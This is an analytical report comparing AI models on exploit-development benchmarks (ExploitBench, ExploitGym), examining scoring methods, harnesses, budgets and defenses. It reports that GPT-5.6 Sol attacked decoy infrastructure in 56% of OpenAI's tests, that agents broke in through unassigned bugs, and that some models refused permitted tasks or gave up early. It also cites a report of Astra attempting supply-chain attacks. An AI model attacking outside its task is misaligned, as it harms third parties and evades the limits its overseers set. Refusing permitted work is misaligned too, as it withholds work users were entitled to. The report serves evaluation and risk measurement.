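| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

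Haiku, MiniMax and Kimi could trigger some bugs but never gained a primitive, and GLM rarely did. Gemini, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet often gained primitives but almost never got out of the V8 sandbox. A pass/fail test of crashes would have shown a fairly smooth decline from Mythos to Haiku, and a pass/fail test of ACE would have shown one strong model and eight identical failures. (Lee and Brumley's conclusion credits six public models with primitives inside the sandbox, but their own figures show five.)

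The sandbox stopped Mythos too, though less often. Mythos gained a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, and on 21 of those (60%) it also gained one outside. It reached ACE on 18 of the 21. Lee and Brumley say that Mythos passes from Tier 3 to Tier 2 nearly every time, but they count only the bugs on which it had already reached Tier 2 or higher, which guarantees a high rate.

The type of bug also mattered. The public models did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, where V8 treats data as the wrong type. Lee and Brumley explain that the relevant code is small and that the route from the error to a primitive is short and well documented. A JIT bug requires the agent to work out how several compiler stages affect one another and when V8 will compile a function. According to their summary, no public model gained a primitive from a JIT bug.

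Lee and Brumley argue that bug type largely stopped mattering for Mythos. Its 18 successes include six WebAssembly type confusions and three bugs from the JIT family. The other nine come from what they call a historical cohort, which they don't break down by type. They also don't say how many bugs of each type Mythos failed on. Mythos could exploit more than one kind of bug, but these numbers aren't enough to tell whether all kinds were equally easy for it to exploit.

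Accounts differ on who ran the tests. According to the paper's ethics statement, Anthropic supplied credits but had no involvement in the measurements. On the website, Lee and Brumley say that they had no access to Mythos and that Anthropic ran its models on its own machines with the benchmark's harness and grader. They say they then checked and reproduced the results. Cheng and colleagues agree with the website. The Mythos figures are therefore Anthropic's own results, verified by the benchmark's creators. That is better evidence than an unverified claim, but outsiders can read full transcripts only for the public models.

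### One set of runs, several headlines

News reports have given Mythos's result as 18 of 41, 21 of 41 or 69%. All three figures come from the same runs.

| Figure for Mythos Preview | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 18 of 41 (44%) | Bugs with ACE in any of three uncoached runs |
| 16 of 41 (39%) | Bugs with ACE in any of three coached runs |
| 21 of 41 (51%) | Bugs with ACE in any of those six runs |
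| 9.55 of 16 (60%) | Average points per uncoached run |
| 9.90 of 16 (62%) | Average points per coached run |
| 68% | Leaderboard percentage, uncoached |
| 69% | Leaderboard percentage, coached |

In the coached runs, the harness automatically reminded a model to keep working and submit what it had. Mythos reached ACE on 16 bugs with coaching, including 13 of the 18 it had already solved without coaching. The other three bring its total to 21. Cheng and colleagues explain that this total combines both kinds of run, so Mythos had six chances at each bug. The total is a fair count of the bugs Mythos has ever exploited, but comparing it with another model's best of three would be unfair.

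The 69% is harder to trace. By May 18, 2026, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard showed it next to the average of 9.90 points for the coached runs, but 9.90 out of 16 is 62%. The percentage probably counts every flag an agent earned in at least one of three runs, while the average treats each run separately. Suppose an agent earns 2 flags on a bug in its first run, the same 2 plus 4 more in its second, and all 16 in its third. It averages 8 points per run, or 50%, but it has earned 100% of the flags at least once.

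Haiku's scores with coaching fit this explanation. They average 2.12 of 16 points, or 13%, but the leaderboard shows 14%. If each flag that Haiku earned at least once counts once, the total estimated from the per-bug scores is about 90 of the 656 possible flags (41 bugs times 16), or 14%. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the leaderboard, describes the percentage as the average fraction of flags across runs, which fits the 62% but not the 69%.

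Neither percentage measures how often Mythos takes control of V8, since an agent could score 50% by earning half the flags on every bug without ever reaching ACE. The ACE count is better for judging how dangerous a model is, while the share of flags is more useful for comparing models that have not yet reached ACE.

The same caution applies to GPT-5.5. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, says the model got past the sandbox on around 50% of the vulnerabilities. The leaderboard shows 10 of 41, or 24%, even in GPT-5.5's best configuration. Bugcrowd may have counted the 22 bugs on which GPT-5.5, with coaching, gained primitives inside the sandbox, but the sandbox held in those cases.

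### Later models

In June 2026, the leaderboard still had coached Mythos Preview in first place with 69%. The scores since then come from developers.

The website LLM Stats lists a self-reported score of 78% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but has not verified it. Neither Lee and Brumley's June leaderboard nor the comparison OpenAI published in September includes a score for Fable 5, so neither confirms the figure. It is also unclear what the score measures. LLM Stats describes it as the share of challenges in which the model captured the target, which would mean ACE on 32 of 41 bugs. But if it is the share of flags, as on the official leaderboard, Fable 5 could have reached ACE on far fewer bugs. For example, ACE on 23 bugs and 8 flags on each of the other 18 would also give 78%.

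OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* includes the September comparison, with scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards it uses in public products. Sol's 78.5% is presumably either a share of flags or an average over several attempts, because no whole number of solved bugs gives that score (32 of 41 is 78.0% and 33 of 41 is 80.5%). Whichever way OpenAI counted, an agent can reach Astra's 100% only with ACE on every bug.

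A small difference between one of these scores and a leaderboard score means little. Mythos's score differs by seven points depending on whether it is the average per run or counts every flag earned at least once, which is more than enough to change its rank among close competitors. The scoring method cannot explain the much larger gap between Mythos's 69% and Astra's 100%.

OpenAI was concerned that its models might have learned about the old bugs in training, so it built a new private set of V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra found two zero-days on this set and scored 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports nearly 40% for Astra but around 12% for Sol. OpenAI may have used different settings or a different version of the set for the two Sol figures.

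Astra's score may have fallen from 100% to 39% because it had memorized many of the older exploits, or because the new bugs are harder. Somebody had exploited every bug in ExploitBench, but OpenAI describes the new set only as recent vulnerabilities, some of which may be much harder to exploit or even impossible. Someone would have to exploit the new bugs by hand to find out how much of the drop comes from their difficulty.

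### Did the models run out of ideas or out of turns?

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stalled because of the limits of their reasoning, not because 300 turns were too few. The distinction matters for predicting risk because an attacker can buy more turns today but has to wait for a better model.

The 300-turn cap alone is unlikely to explain the results. ExploitBench's best evidence for this is that runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most failed runs would have used all 300 if the cap had been the main obstacle. But a model that stops early may have given up too soon. When the harness prompted GPT-5.5 to keep working, the number of bugs on which it gained primitives inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. It still did not reach ACE, so persistence helped more in the middle of the ladder than at the top.

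ExploitBench also points out that Mythos completed its exploits in the same 300 turns, so the budget was large enough for Mythos. A slower model might need 600 turns to do the same thing, and the test would not reveal it.

Lee and Brumley's remaining argument is that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. Their data don't show this. In its successful runs, Mythos could read and write inside the cage by turn 60 and usually reached ACE between turns 110 and 200. Even if the claim were true, it would support the opposite conclusion, because a model that gained its first primitive at turn 160 and needed ten times as many turns for the next step would run out of turns long before reaching it.

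Sonnet 4.6 took 172 turns on average to gain its first primitive and GLM 5.1 took 192, which left them little more than a third of the budget for everything else. These averages have a similar problem, because they include only the runs that succeeded. A run that would have gained a primitive at turn 350 counts as a failure and is left out.

The leaderboard also includes a result that the paper leaves out. GPT-5.5 escaped the V8 sandbox on 10 bugs and reached ACE on two when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with coaching and a cap on turns. In the primary arm, it escaped on two bugs and never reached ACE. Since the model was the same, at least some of its failures in the primary arm were not due to limits of its reasoning. A direct test would be to give the stalled models a thousand turns or more in both harnesses. Until someone does that, the primary arm is best read as a record of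 what these models did in one plain setup.

### What the patch gives away, and what the grader leaves out

The patches show where the flaw is, and many include a test that exercises it, which Lee and Brumley left in. This is why all nine models reached the vulnerable code on at least 38 of 41 bugs, and it may also have helped them trigger the bugs. The setup matches an attack on an N-day, so it doesn't test whether a model would have found the bug by itself.

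Memorization is a harder problem, because all 41 bugs are public and Lee and Brumley held none back. The random challenges defeat only copied answers, like the random flags that later testers planted in XBOW's public set. An agent that remembers how an exploit works can still write code to recalculate the addresses. Lee and Brumley saw models reuse general techniques, which they consider similar to what human experts do, but saw no exploit copied line by line. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out memorization.

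One case suggests that memorization isn't the whole explanation. For a bug from 2023, Cheng and colleagues report that the known public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex, and nobody had published it. This is strong evidence that Mythos did original work on this bug, but it doesn't show how Mythos solved the other 17.

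Future scores may be even harder to interpret. The tasks and the grader are public, and Lee and Brumley recommend using deterministic graders like this one to reward models during training. If a developer trained a model on these 41 tasks, the model would have practiced on the test itself. Tasks built from new bugs would help, and Lee and Brumley say they can build one from any V8 patch that fits their rules. They don't plan to hold back undisclosed bugs, since that would mean keeping zero-days for the sake of a test.

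ExploitBench also doesn't measure how reliably an exploit would work against real targets. The agent can practice on the exact version of V8 that the grader will use. A real attacker often doesn't know which version a victim is running, may get only one try, and has to avoid security software. The attacker also needs code that does something useful after the break-in, such as staying on the machine, while an ExploitBench agent only has to change the name of a thread. Mythos's result of 18 out of 41 is therefore not an estimate of how many attacks on real Chrome users would succeed.

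## Testing many kinds of software with ExploitGym

ExploitBench measures how well an agent attacks one browser component. An agent that does well there may still fail against an operating system. ExploitGym tests a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs (such as the video tool FFmpeg), the V8 JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls what every other program may do.

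ExploitGym has about 22 times as many tasks as ExploitBench, but its builders know less about each one. They have no working exploit for most of the bugs, so some tasks may be impossible. They grade each attempt only as a success or a failure, and in the main test each model gets one attempt per task.

The academic members of the team designed the benchmark. It ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and co-authors from all three companies commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the tests.

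### Where the tasks come from

Wang and colleagues used only bugs that developers had already patched. Many were found by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it malfunction.

| Target | Tasks | Sources | Defenses the tester can switch on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520, from 161 projects | CyberGym's collection of fuzzing finds; a public vulnerability database | Random memory addresses; stack canaries |
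| V8 | 185 | Reports from Google's fuzzer; reports from people | Random memory addresses; the V8 sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | kernelCTF, a Google program that collects kernel exploits; syzbot, an automatic kernel fuzzer | Random kernel address; limits on user namespaces |

A stack canary is a secret value that a program keeps next to important data and checks to detect overwriting. User namespaces are a Linux feature that gives an ordinary process some administrator-like powers inside an isolated environment, which also lets it reach more of the kernel's code.

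For the ordinary programs, Wang and colleagues left out software that runs scripts with access to files or the command line, because an "exploit" for it would be a single line of script. They also added bugs that people had found without fuzzing, for example by reading code. These bugs had no crashing input, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proofs of concept and the researchers checked them by hand. They kept only the bugs with a working proof of concept, so this part of the set may lean toward bugs that a Claude model can already trigger.

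All the V8 bugs date from after the V8 sandbox became standard. Google keeps its fuzzer's inputs private, so the researchers used the tests that V8's developers publish with each patch. They started with 403 candidates and kept the 185 they could reproduce.

The kernelCTF bugs came with complete exploits and detailed explanations. People and AI agents worked together to cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the bug. The researchers took serious memory errors and data races from syzbot. In a data race, two parts of the kernel use the same memory at once and the outcome depends on timing.

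### What the agent has to do

The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and a proof of concept. It develops its attack on its own copy of the program and then tries it on a separate copy, which it can restart whenever it breaks something.

Wang and colleagues say that withholding the patch by default makes the test more realistic. This is true for an attacker who has found a new bug and has only a crash to work with, but less so for one using an N-day, since anyone can usually read the patch for an open-source program. ExploitBench supplies the patch, so it is closer to the N-day case.

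In ExploitGym, the flag is a secret string, new for each run, that the agent does not have permission to read. In the tasks on ordinary programs and V8, a small helper program with administrator rights can read the flag, and the agent has to take over the target to start the helper. The researchers removed V8's built-in test commands for reading files and running programs, since those commands would have made this trivial. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts as a restricted process in a virtual machine and needs kernel-level privileges to read the disk that holds the flag.

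Some proofs of concept give the agent very little help. In one V8 task, the supplied file crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the version under attack. GPT-5.4 identified the underlying bug, found another way to trigger it that allowed access to memory that should have been off limits, and used that access to develop an exploit that achieved ACE. The bug report was written after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized it. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned V8's defenses back on.

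Even an expert may be unable to exploit many of the other bugs, because a fuzzer reports any illegal use of memory, including errors that give an attacker no useful control. Outside the kernelCTF tasks, Wang and colleagues generally have no exploit to prove that a task is solvable. They note the benefit that a model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody has published. However, the lack of known exploits also leaves the highest possible score unknown.

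Another drawback of impossible tasks is that an agent can only pass them by cheating. OpenAI added decoy targets to the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried to, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

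### Checking which bug the agent used

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag and the AI judge approves the attempt, because an agent can capture the flag without using the assigned bug. The judge reads the full record of the run, the exploit, and the description of the bug.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges of whether a run had used the assigned bug. Two of the researchers separately classified 59 runs that had captured a flag, then settled their disagreements and dropped one run that neither could classify. GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on all 58 remaining runs, and Claude matched it on 56. This is good evidence that the judges work, because 28 of the 58 runs had used an unrelated bug, so a judge that approved every run would have matched only 30.

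Claude made two mistakes as a judge, both times approving an exploit for an unrelated bug. This hardly matters for most models, because Claude and a second judge scored every run, and people decided the 19 of 313 runs on which the two disagreed. But Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and Claude was the only judge of those runs.

Mythos's score may therefore be slightly too high. In the audit, Claude wrongly approved 2 of 28 exploits for unrelated bugs, or 7%. Even if it wrongly approved 20% of such exploits in Mythos's runs, only about 17 of Mythos's 157 successes would be wrong, leaving 140, still more than any other model in the test.

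### Results with the defenses off

The main test turned off the defenses in the table above and gave each model up to two hours per task.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
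| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest models succeeded about as often on V8 tasks as on ordinary programs. Mythos solved 21% of the tasks in each group, GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the ordinary programs and 15% of the V8 tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 7% and 8%. These rates don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that V8 is substantially harder. The counts for ordinary programs are higher because there are nearly three times as many of them. Even the rates are an unreliable measure of difficulty, since one group may contain a larger share of impossible tasks.

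The kernel does look harder to exploit. Mythos solved 6% of the kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 11%, while no other model solved more than one task. An attacker has trouble predicting the layout of kernel memory because every running process shares it, and some of the bugs depend on timing they can't fully control. A failed attempt also tends to crash the machine and leave few clues.

GPT-5.5 came second overall on ExploitGym but solved almost twice as many kernel tasks as Mythos. The total score doesn't show this difference because 58% of the tasks involve ordinary programs, and a benchmark limited to V8 would not have measured it at all. The kernel results are more useful than the total for judging the risk to Linux servers.

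Some of the low scores reflect models stopping early. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. According to the run logs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped after concluding that a bug was impossible to exploit. Stopping early is the right decision on a task that really is impossible, but it earns no points. GPT-5.4 also refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the test bypassed the developers' outer safety filters, which would have blocked GPT-5.5 entirely.

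The comparison between the top two models is also not quite equal. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos received an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that all models had identical prompts. Wang and colleagues' account is more specific and so more believable, but neither account shows how much the extra file helped. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is fairer, because both ran in the same version of Codex at the same reasoning setting. Successes rose from 54 with the March 5, 2026 version of GPT-5.4 to 120 with the April 23 version of GPT-5.5, seven weeks later.

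### When the agent breaks in another way

Mythos captured 69 flags that did not count as successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. In most of these cases, the agent was studying the assigned bug when it noticed a more powerful flaw nearby and switched to that one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned bug was a dead end and looked for another flaw. It usually searched by reading the source code, but in a few runs it set up its own fuzzing.

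Any of these results would be useful to an attacker. For judging whether a model can break into a given program, the strict rule discards almost half of the evidence about GPT-5.5. It also makes the two leading models look further apart, since Mythos is ahead by 37 successes but only 16 flags.

Wang and colleagues give two good reasons for the rule. It allows a fair comparison, because every model has to exploit the same bug. It also suits a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is, since she learns nothing about that bug if an agent gets in through a different one.

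The extra flags are weaker evidence that models can discover new vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues say that the agents found these flaws independently, "even without prior knowledge of specific flaws", but also that agents may already know about bugs in old versions of software, and every target in the benchmark is an old version. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's later tests, Astra failed to exploit its assigned vulnerability and recalled a different known one. Telling discovery from memory would require checking whether each alternative bug was public before the model's training data ended.

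It is best to publish both the count of successes, which measures skill at exploiting an assigned bug, and the count of flags, which more closely reflects the danger to anyone who runs unpatched software.

### Turning the defenses back on

Wang and colleagues then took the tasks that each model had solved and ran them again with the standard defenses on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
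|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Mythos lost 71% of its successes and four of the seven models lost everything. Cheap defenses that most systems already use therefore still stop most of these attacks. They clearly don't stop all of them, and Mythos kept almost half of its V8 exploits. (The paper says that agents still succeeded on 37 ordinary programs, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks. These figures are the sums of the columns, so they count a task twice if two models solved it.)

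Mythos's score of 45 with defenses on is probably lower than it would have been on the full benchmark, because the rerun left out the 741 tasks that Mythos had failed the first time. It might have solved a few of those on a second attempt, even against the defenses.

However, the defenses may not have caused the whole drop, because an agent that exploits a bug once can fail the next time by chance. If Mythos were as unreliable here as on ExploitBench, where it typically succeeded in two of three runs on a bug it could exploit, about 50 of its 157 successes would have disappeared in a rerun under the same conditions. The researchers could have measured this effect by also repeating the solved tasks with the defenses off.

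The kernel figures are also complicated by the fact that restricting user namespaces, one of the defenses, can cut off the part of the kernel that contains the bug. This makes the task impossible rather than making the exploit harder to write.

### How much the models overlap

In the two-hour runs, Mythos and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks. Mythos alone solved another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 26. The five weaker models added only four tasks that neither of these two solved. Together, the seven models solved 190 tasks, 21% more than Mythos did. The best single score therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can use several models.

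The models may use different strategies or ways of reasoning, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but luck would produce some of the same pattern because each model had only one attempt. On ExploitBench, Mythos with coaching repeated only 13 of its 18 uncoached successes. A second run on ExploitGym would show how many of GPT-5.5's 26 extra tasks Mythos could also solve.

Adding longer runs of Mythos and Opus 4.6, which had six hours per task, brings the total number of tasks solved to 239, so at least that many are possible with defenses off. Mythos's 157 is therefore between 17% of the possible tasks, if all 898 are possible, and 66%, if only those 239 are. The paper's results can't narrow this range much.

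### Breadth compared with detail

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks with exploitation tasks had at most 200 tasks and mostly used hacking puzzles or ordinary programs. Wang's team wanted many real targets and a way to measure the effect of each defense. Lee and Brumley instead wanted to measure how far an agent gets in a failed attempt, without relying on an AI judge.

Grading all of ExploitGym the way ExploitBench does would be hard, because ExploitBench's checks are specific to V8 and new ones would be needed for the kernel and 161 other projects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pass/fail rule misses partial progress, such as the ability to read or write memory at a chosen address.

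The choice of bugs also has a large effect on the scores. With V8's defenses on, Mythos exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%) but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs (9%). The tests differed in several ways, including the number of attempts. ExploitBench gave Mythos three attempts at each bug, while ExploitGym gave it one, plus a rerun if it succeeded. But the biggest difference is probably that somebody had already exploited every bug in ExploitBench, whereas ExploitGym includes whatever Google's fuzzer found. Within ExploitGym, agents also did better on V8 bugs reported by people than on those from the fuzzer, so neither percentage should be read as the share of all V8 bugs that Mythos can exploit.

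The gap between models also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that scores on older tests were too close to the maximum to show how far Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5, and that ExploitBench and ExploitGym made the difference visible. GPT-5.5 looks far behind Mythos in ExploitBench's main test, where it never reached ACE, but fairly close on ExploitGym, partly because the defenses were turned off there and GPT-5.5 could use OpenAI's own harness.

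Researchers can also use a broad benchmark to check guesses based on a narrow one. Bugcrowd acknowledges that ExploitBench doesn't test easier targets, but says the results strongly suggest that public models can already fully exploit less hardened software. ExploitGym's results support this for GPT-5.5, which exploited 71 ordinary programs with standard defenses off and 10 with them on. The support is much weaker for the other public models. With the defenses on, GPT-5.4 exploited two of these programs and the rest exploited none.

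ExploitBench is more useful for seeing whether a model is getting close to a full exploit on a hard target, while ExploitGym is better for estimating how many kinds of software are at risk once a model can write full exploits.

### Later models

Anthropic has since replaced CyberGym with ExploitGym in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, because CyberGym had become too easy. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 and close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit. With six hours, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5.

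These results are not directly comparable with the original ones. Anthropic's version has 869 tasks (502 ordinary programs, 181 V8 bugs and 186 kernel bugs), 29 fewer than before, which could change a score by about a percentage point. The change of judge is more worrying, because in Anthropic's tests the model under evaluation decides whether its own exploits used the assigned bug. The human audit covered only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as judges, so its results don't carry over to newer models. A model that misunderstood which bug it was exploiting could easily make the same mistake when it reviews the run, although a stronger model may well be a better judge overall. Anthropic could avoid the problem by using one fixed judge for every model.

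OpenAI reports a 42.4% success rate for GPT-6 Astra, which it tested without production safeguards. If this is a single count over the original 898 tasks, the model solved 381 of them. No whole number of solved tasks out of 869 gives 42.4%, so OpenAI either used the original set or averaged several attempts.

Astra's score is a large improvement even on a cautious reading. If OpenAI applied the judge's rule, Astra's 381 is more than twice Mythos Preview's 157. If OpenAI counted every captured flag, the fair comparison is with Mythos Preview's 226, which Astra exceeds by 69%. Differences in time limits or the number of attempts could account for part of the increase. If the 381 are true successes, at least that many tasks are solvable, well above the previous minimum of 239, so many of the bugs that no model exploited in the original tests are exploitable.

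## Setting the budget, the tools and the number of attempts

A benchmark score applies to a model with a particular harness and budget. ExploitBench tested GPT-5.5 on the same bugs in three setups, which varied in the harness and in whether the model got reminders to keep going. GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the V8 sandbox on 13, 22 and 20 bugs, at an average cost of $51, $67 and $10 per run, respectively.

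### What each kind of cap holds equal

Every benchmark has to stop a failing agent at some point. Builders can limit the number of turns, clock time, money spent or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

| Cap | What it holds equal | Models it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Rounds of thinking and acting | Those that take many small steps |
| Clock time | How long the attack may last | Those with a slow or overloaded provider |
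| Tokens | Amount of text processed | Those that reason at length |
| Money | What the attacker pays | Those with high prices |

Lee and Brumley rejected a spending cap because prices differ about tenfold among the models they tested. The cost of a run also depends on how the harness sends its requests, since providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. In their tests, nearly all requests received this discount when sent directly to the providers, but none did when sent through an intermediary, and a run then cost about twice as much for the same score.

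Their argument against clock time is also sound, but their main example exaggerates the problem. They cite an eightfold spread in turns among ExploitGym's models under the same two-hour limit, which matches the averages Wang and colleagues report, from 54 model calls per task for Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.7 made so few calls mainly because it tended to give up early. The models' speeds ranged from 2.1 calls per minute for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, so speed explains a difference of about 2.6 times, which is still enough to make a two-hour limit unequal.

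In ExploitBench, Haiku 4.5 took an average of 32 turns to reach the vulnerable code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 144, or 4.5 times as many. In clock time, Haiku took about three minutes and Gemini almost four hours, more than 80 times as long. Gemini's times vary widely, probably because some of its runs stalled while waiting for the provider.

However, the amount of work in a turn varies. A turn nominally includes one tool call, but Lee and Brumley urge models in their instructions to make several in the same response. A model that follows this advice gets more done in 300 turns. XBOW's cap on actions has a similar weakness, so Ziegler also compared models by how much text they wrote, measured in output tokens.

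Token caps need a precise definition too. AISI limits the total number of tokens in a run, which is far larger than the output alone because an agent repeatedly rereads its history. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a study of attacks on simulated networks, limits each call to the model to 45,000 tokens and warns that a response cut short by this limit doesn't prove that the whole run had exhausted its budget.

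A builder can set one generous cap and record all four measures instead of choosing just one. She can then work out what each model would have scored under a tighter limit.

### ExploitBench's three arms

Besides the primary arm, Lee and Brumley ran a coaching arm and an arm that used a vendor's own harness. The primary arm's prompt already includes an instruction not to give up, and the coaching arm adds three kinds of reminder. Its harness prompts the model to submit whatever it has after 50 turns without a submission. With a quarter of the turns left, the harness prompts the model to focus on the best capability still within reach. If the model stops early, the harness prompts it to continue.

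| Model | Bugs with primitives inside the sandbox, primary → coached | Average cost per run, primary → coached |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | $51 → $67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | $28 → $20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | $30 → $46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | $5 → $7 |

GPT-5.5's gain is clear, but Gemini's loss is weaker evidence that coaching can do harm. Technical failures in the connection to the model ended about three times as many Gemini runs with coaching as without, and a run that ends early has little chance to score. Gemini also reached the vulnerable code on only 29 bugs, down from 40, although the patch shows where that code is. Lee and Brumley mention the failures but still attribute the drop to coaching. The reminders may have caused the failures, but only a rerun could settle that.

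With coaching, Mythos escaped the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but reached ACE on two fewer. The late reminder may have led it to stop at a lesser capability, though a difference of two bugs could also be due to chance.

The third arm replaced the shared harness with Codex. GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 20 bugs and reached ACE on one. The run that reached ACE cost $17.80, while the average run cost $10, about a fifth of the primary arm's $51. Lee and Brumley attribute the improvement to Codex's instructions and its handling of long histories, and part of the saving to its tendency to stop early.

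Lee and Brumley conclude that a vendor's harness saves time and money but adds little capability. GPT-5.5 did better on the later leaderboard, where it ran in Codex with coaching, which weakens that conclusion. GPT-5.5 was also the only model they tested in its developer's harness, so the data don't show whether Anthropic's or Google's tools would have helped those companies' models as much.

### How long to let an agent run

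Wang and colleagues reran ExploitGym on two models with six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within 30 minutes and then gained almost none. Mythos gained quickly during the first hour and was still solving new tasks well after the second. A two-hour limit was therefore enough to measure Opus 4.6 in that harness but underestimated Mythos.

The two-hour test probably underestimated GPT-5.5 as well. The model ran out of time on 36% of tasks, but the researchers left it out of the longer test because of the cost. They report that Mythos ran out of time on 24% of tasks, which seems too low because their averages imply that its unsuccessful runs lasted about 112 minutes.

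Government testers have found the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post about joint work with the evaluation company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. The average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10, and the larger expense comes from running many tasks repeatedly.

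The budget also affects the length of task a model seems able to handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when given 50 million. The increase is believable, but the 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI reported in May that the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours. The trend in task length over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a small fixed cap can make progress look slower than it is.

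No model finished the attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos was still improving at the 100-million-token limit that AISI set for its cyber ranges.

Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. Exploit development fits this description because the agent can run an attack and see the result.

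To choose a budget, Irregular recommends using *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is tiny because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money only prolongs runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good one for estimating what an attacker would pay. Finding the limit of a model's ability takes a larger budget, because rare late successes can be worth recording even when they are expensive.

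The cost of a successful exploit should include the cost of failed attempts. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average, but its average cost across all 898 tasks was $35 per task, and it solved only 120, which works out to about $260 per success. Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300 per success. A real attacker might pay less by skipping unpromising bugs.

An evaluator can use the same budget for one long run or several short ones. A long run lets an agent build on the primitives it already has, while a fresh start can help when an agent has followed a bad idea for hours. Three ExploitBench runs of 300 turns are therefore not equivalent to one run of 900.

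An "attempt" can also mean either a run or a submission within a run. ExploitBench credits a flag earned by any submission in any of three runs, while another evaluator might allow three submissions per run and average the runs. Best-of-k scores rise as k grows, so evaluators have to report the number of runs, the number of submissions allowed per run and how they combined the runs.

### What the money buys

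XBOW compared Mythos Preview with other models by actions, output tokens and cost, and the results differed by measure. Mythos Preview needed far fewer actions than Opus 4.6 but had only a modest advantage over GPT-5.5. Ziegler reports a much clearer lead in output tokens.

But he also switched from success rates to odds (successes divided by failures) at the same time. An improvement from 90% to 95% looks small as a rate, but it raises the odds from 9 to 19. This change may account for part of the clearer lead.

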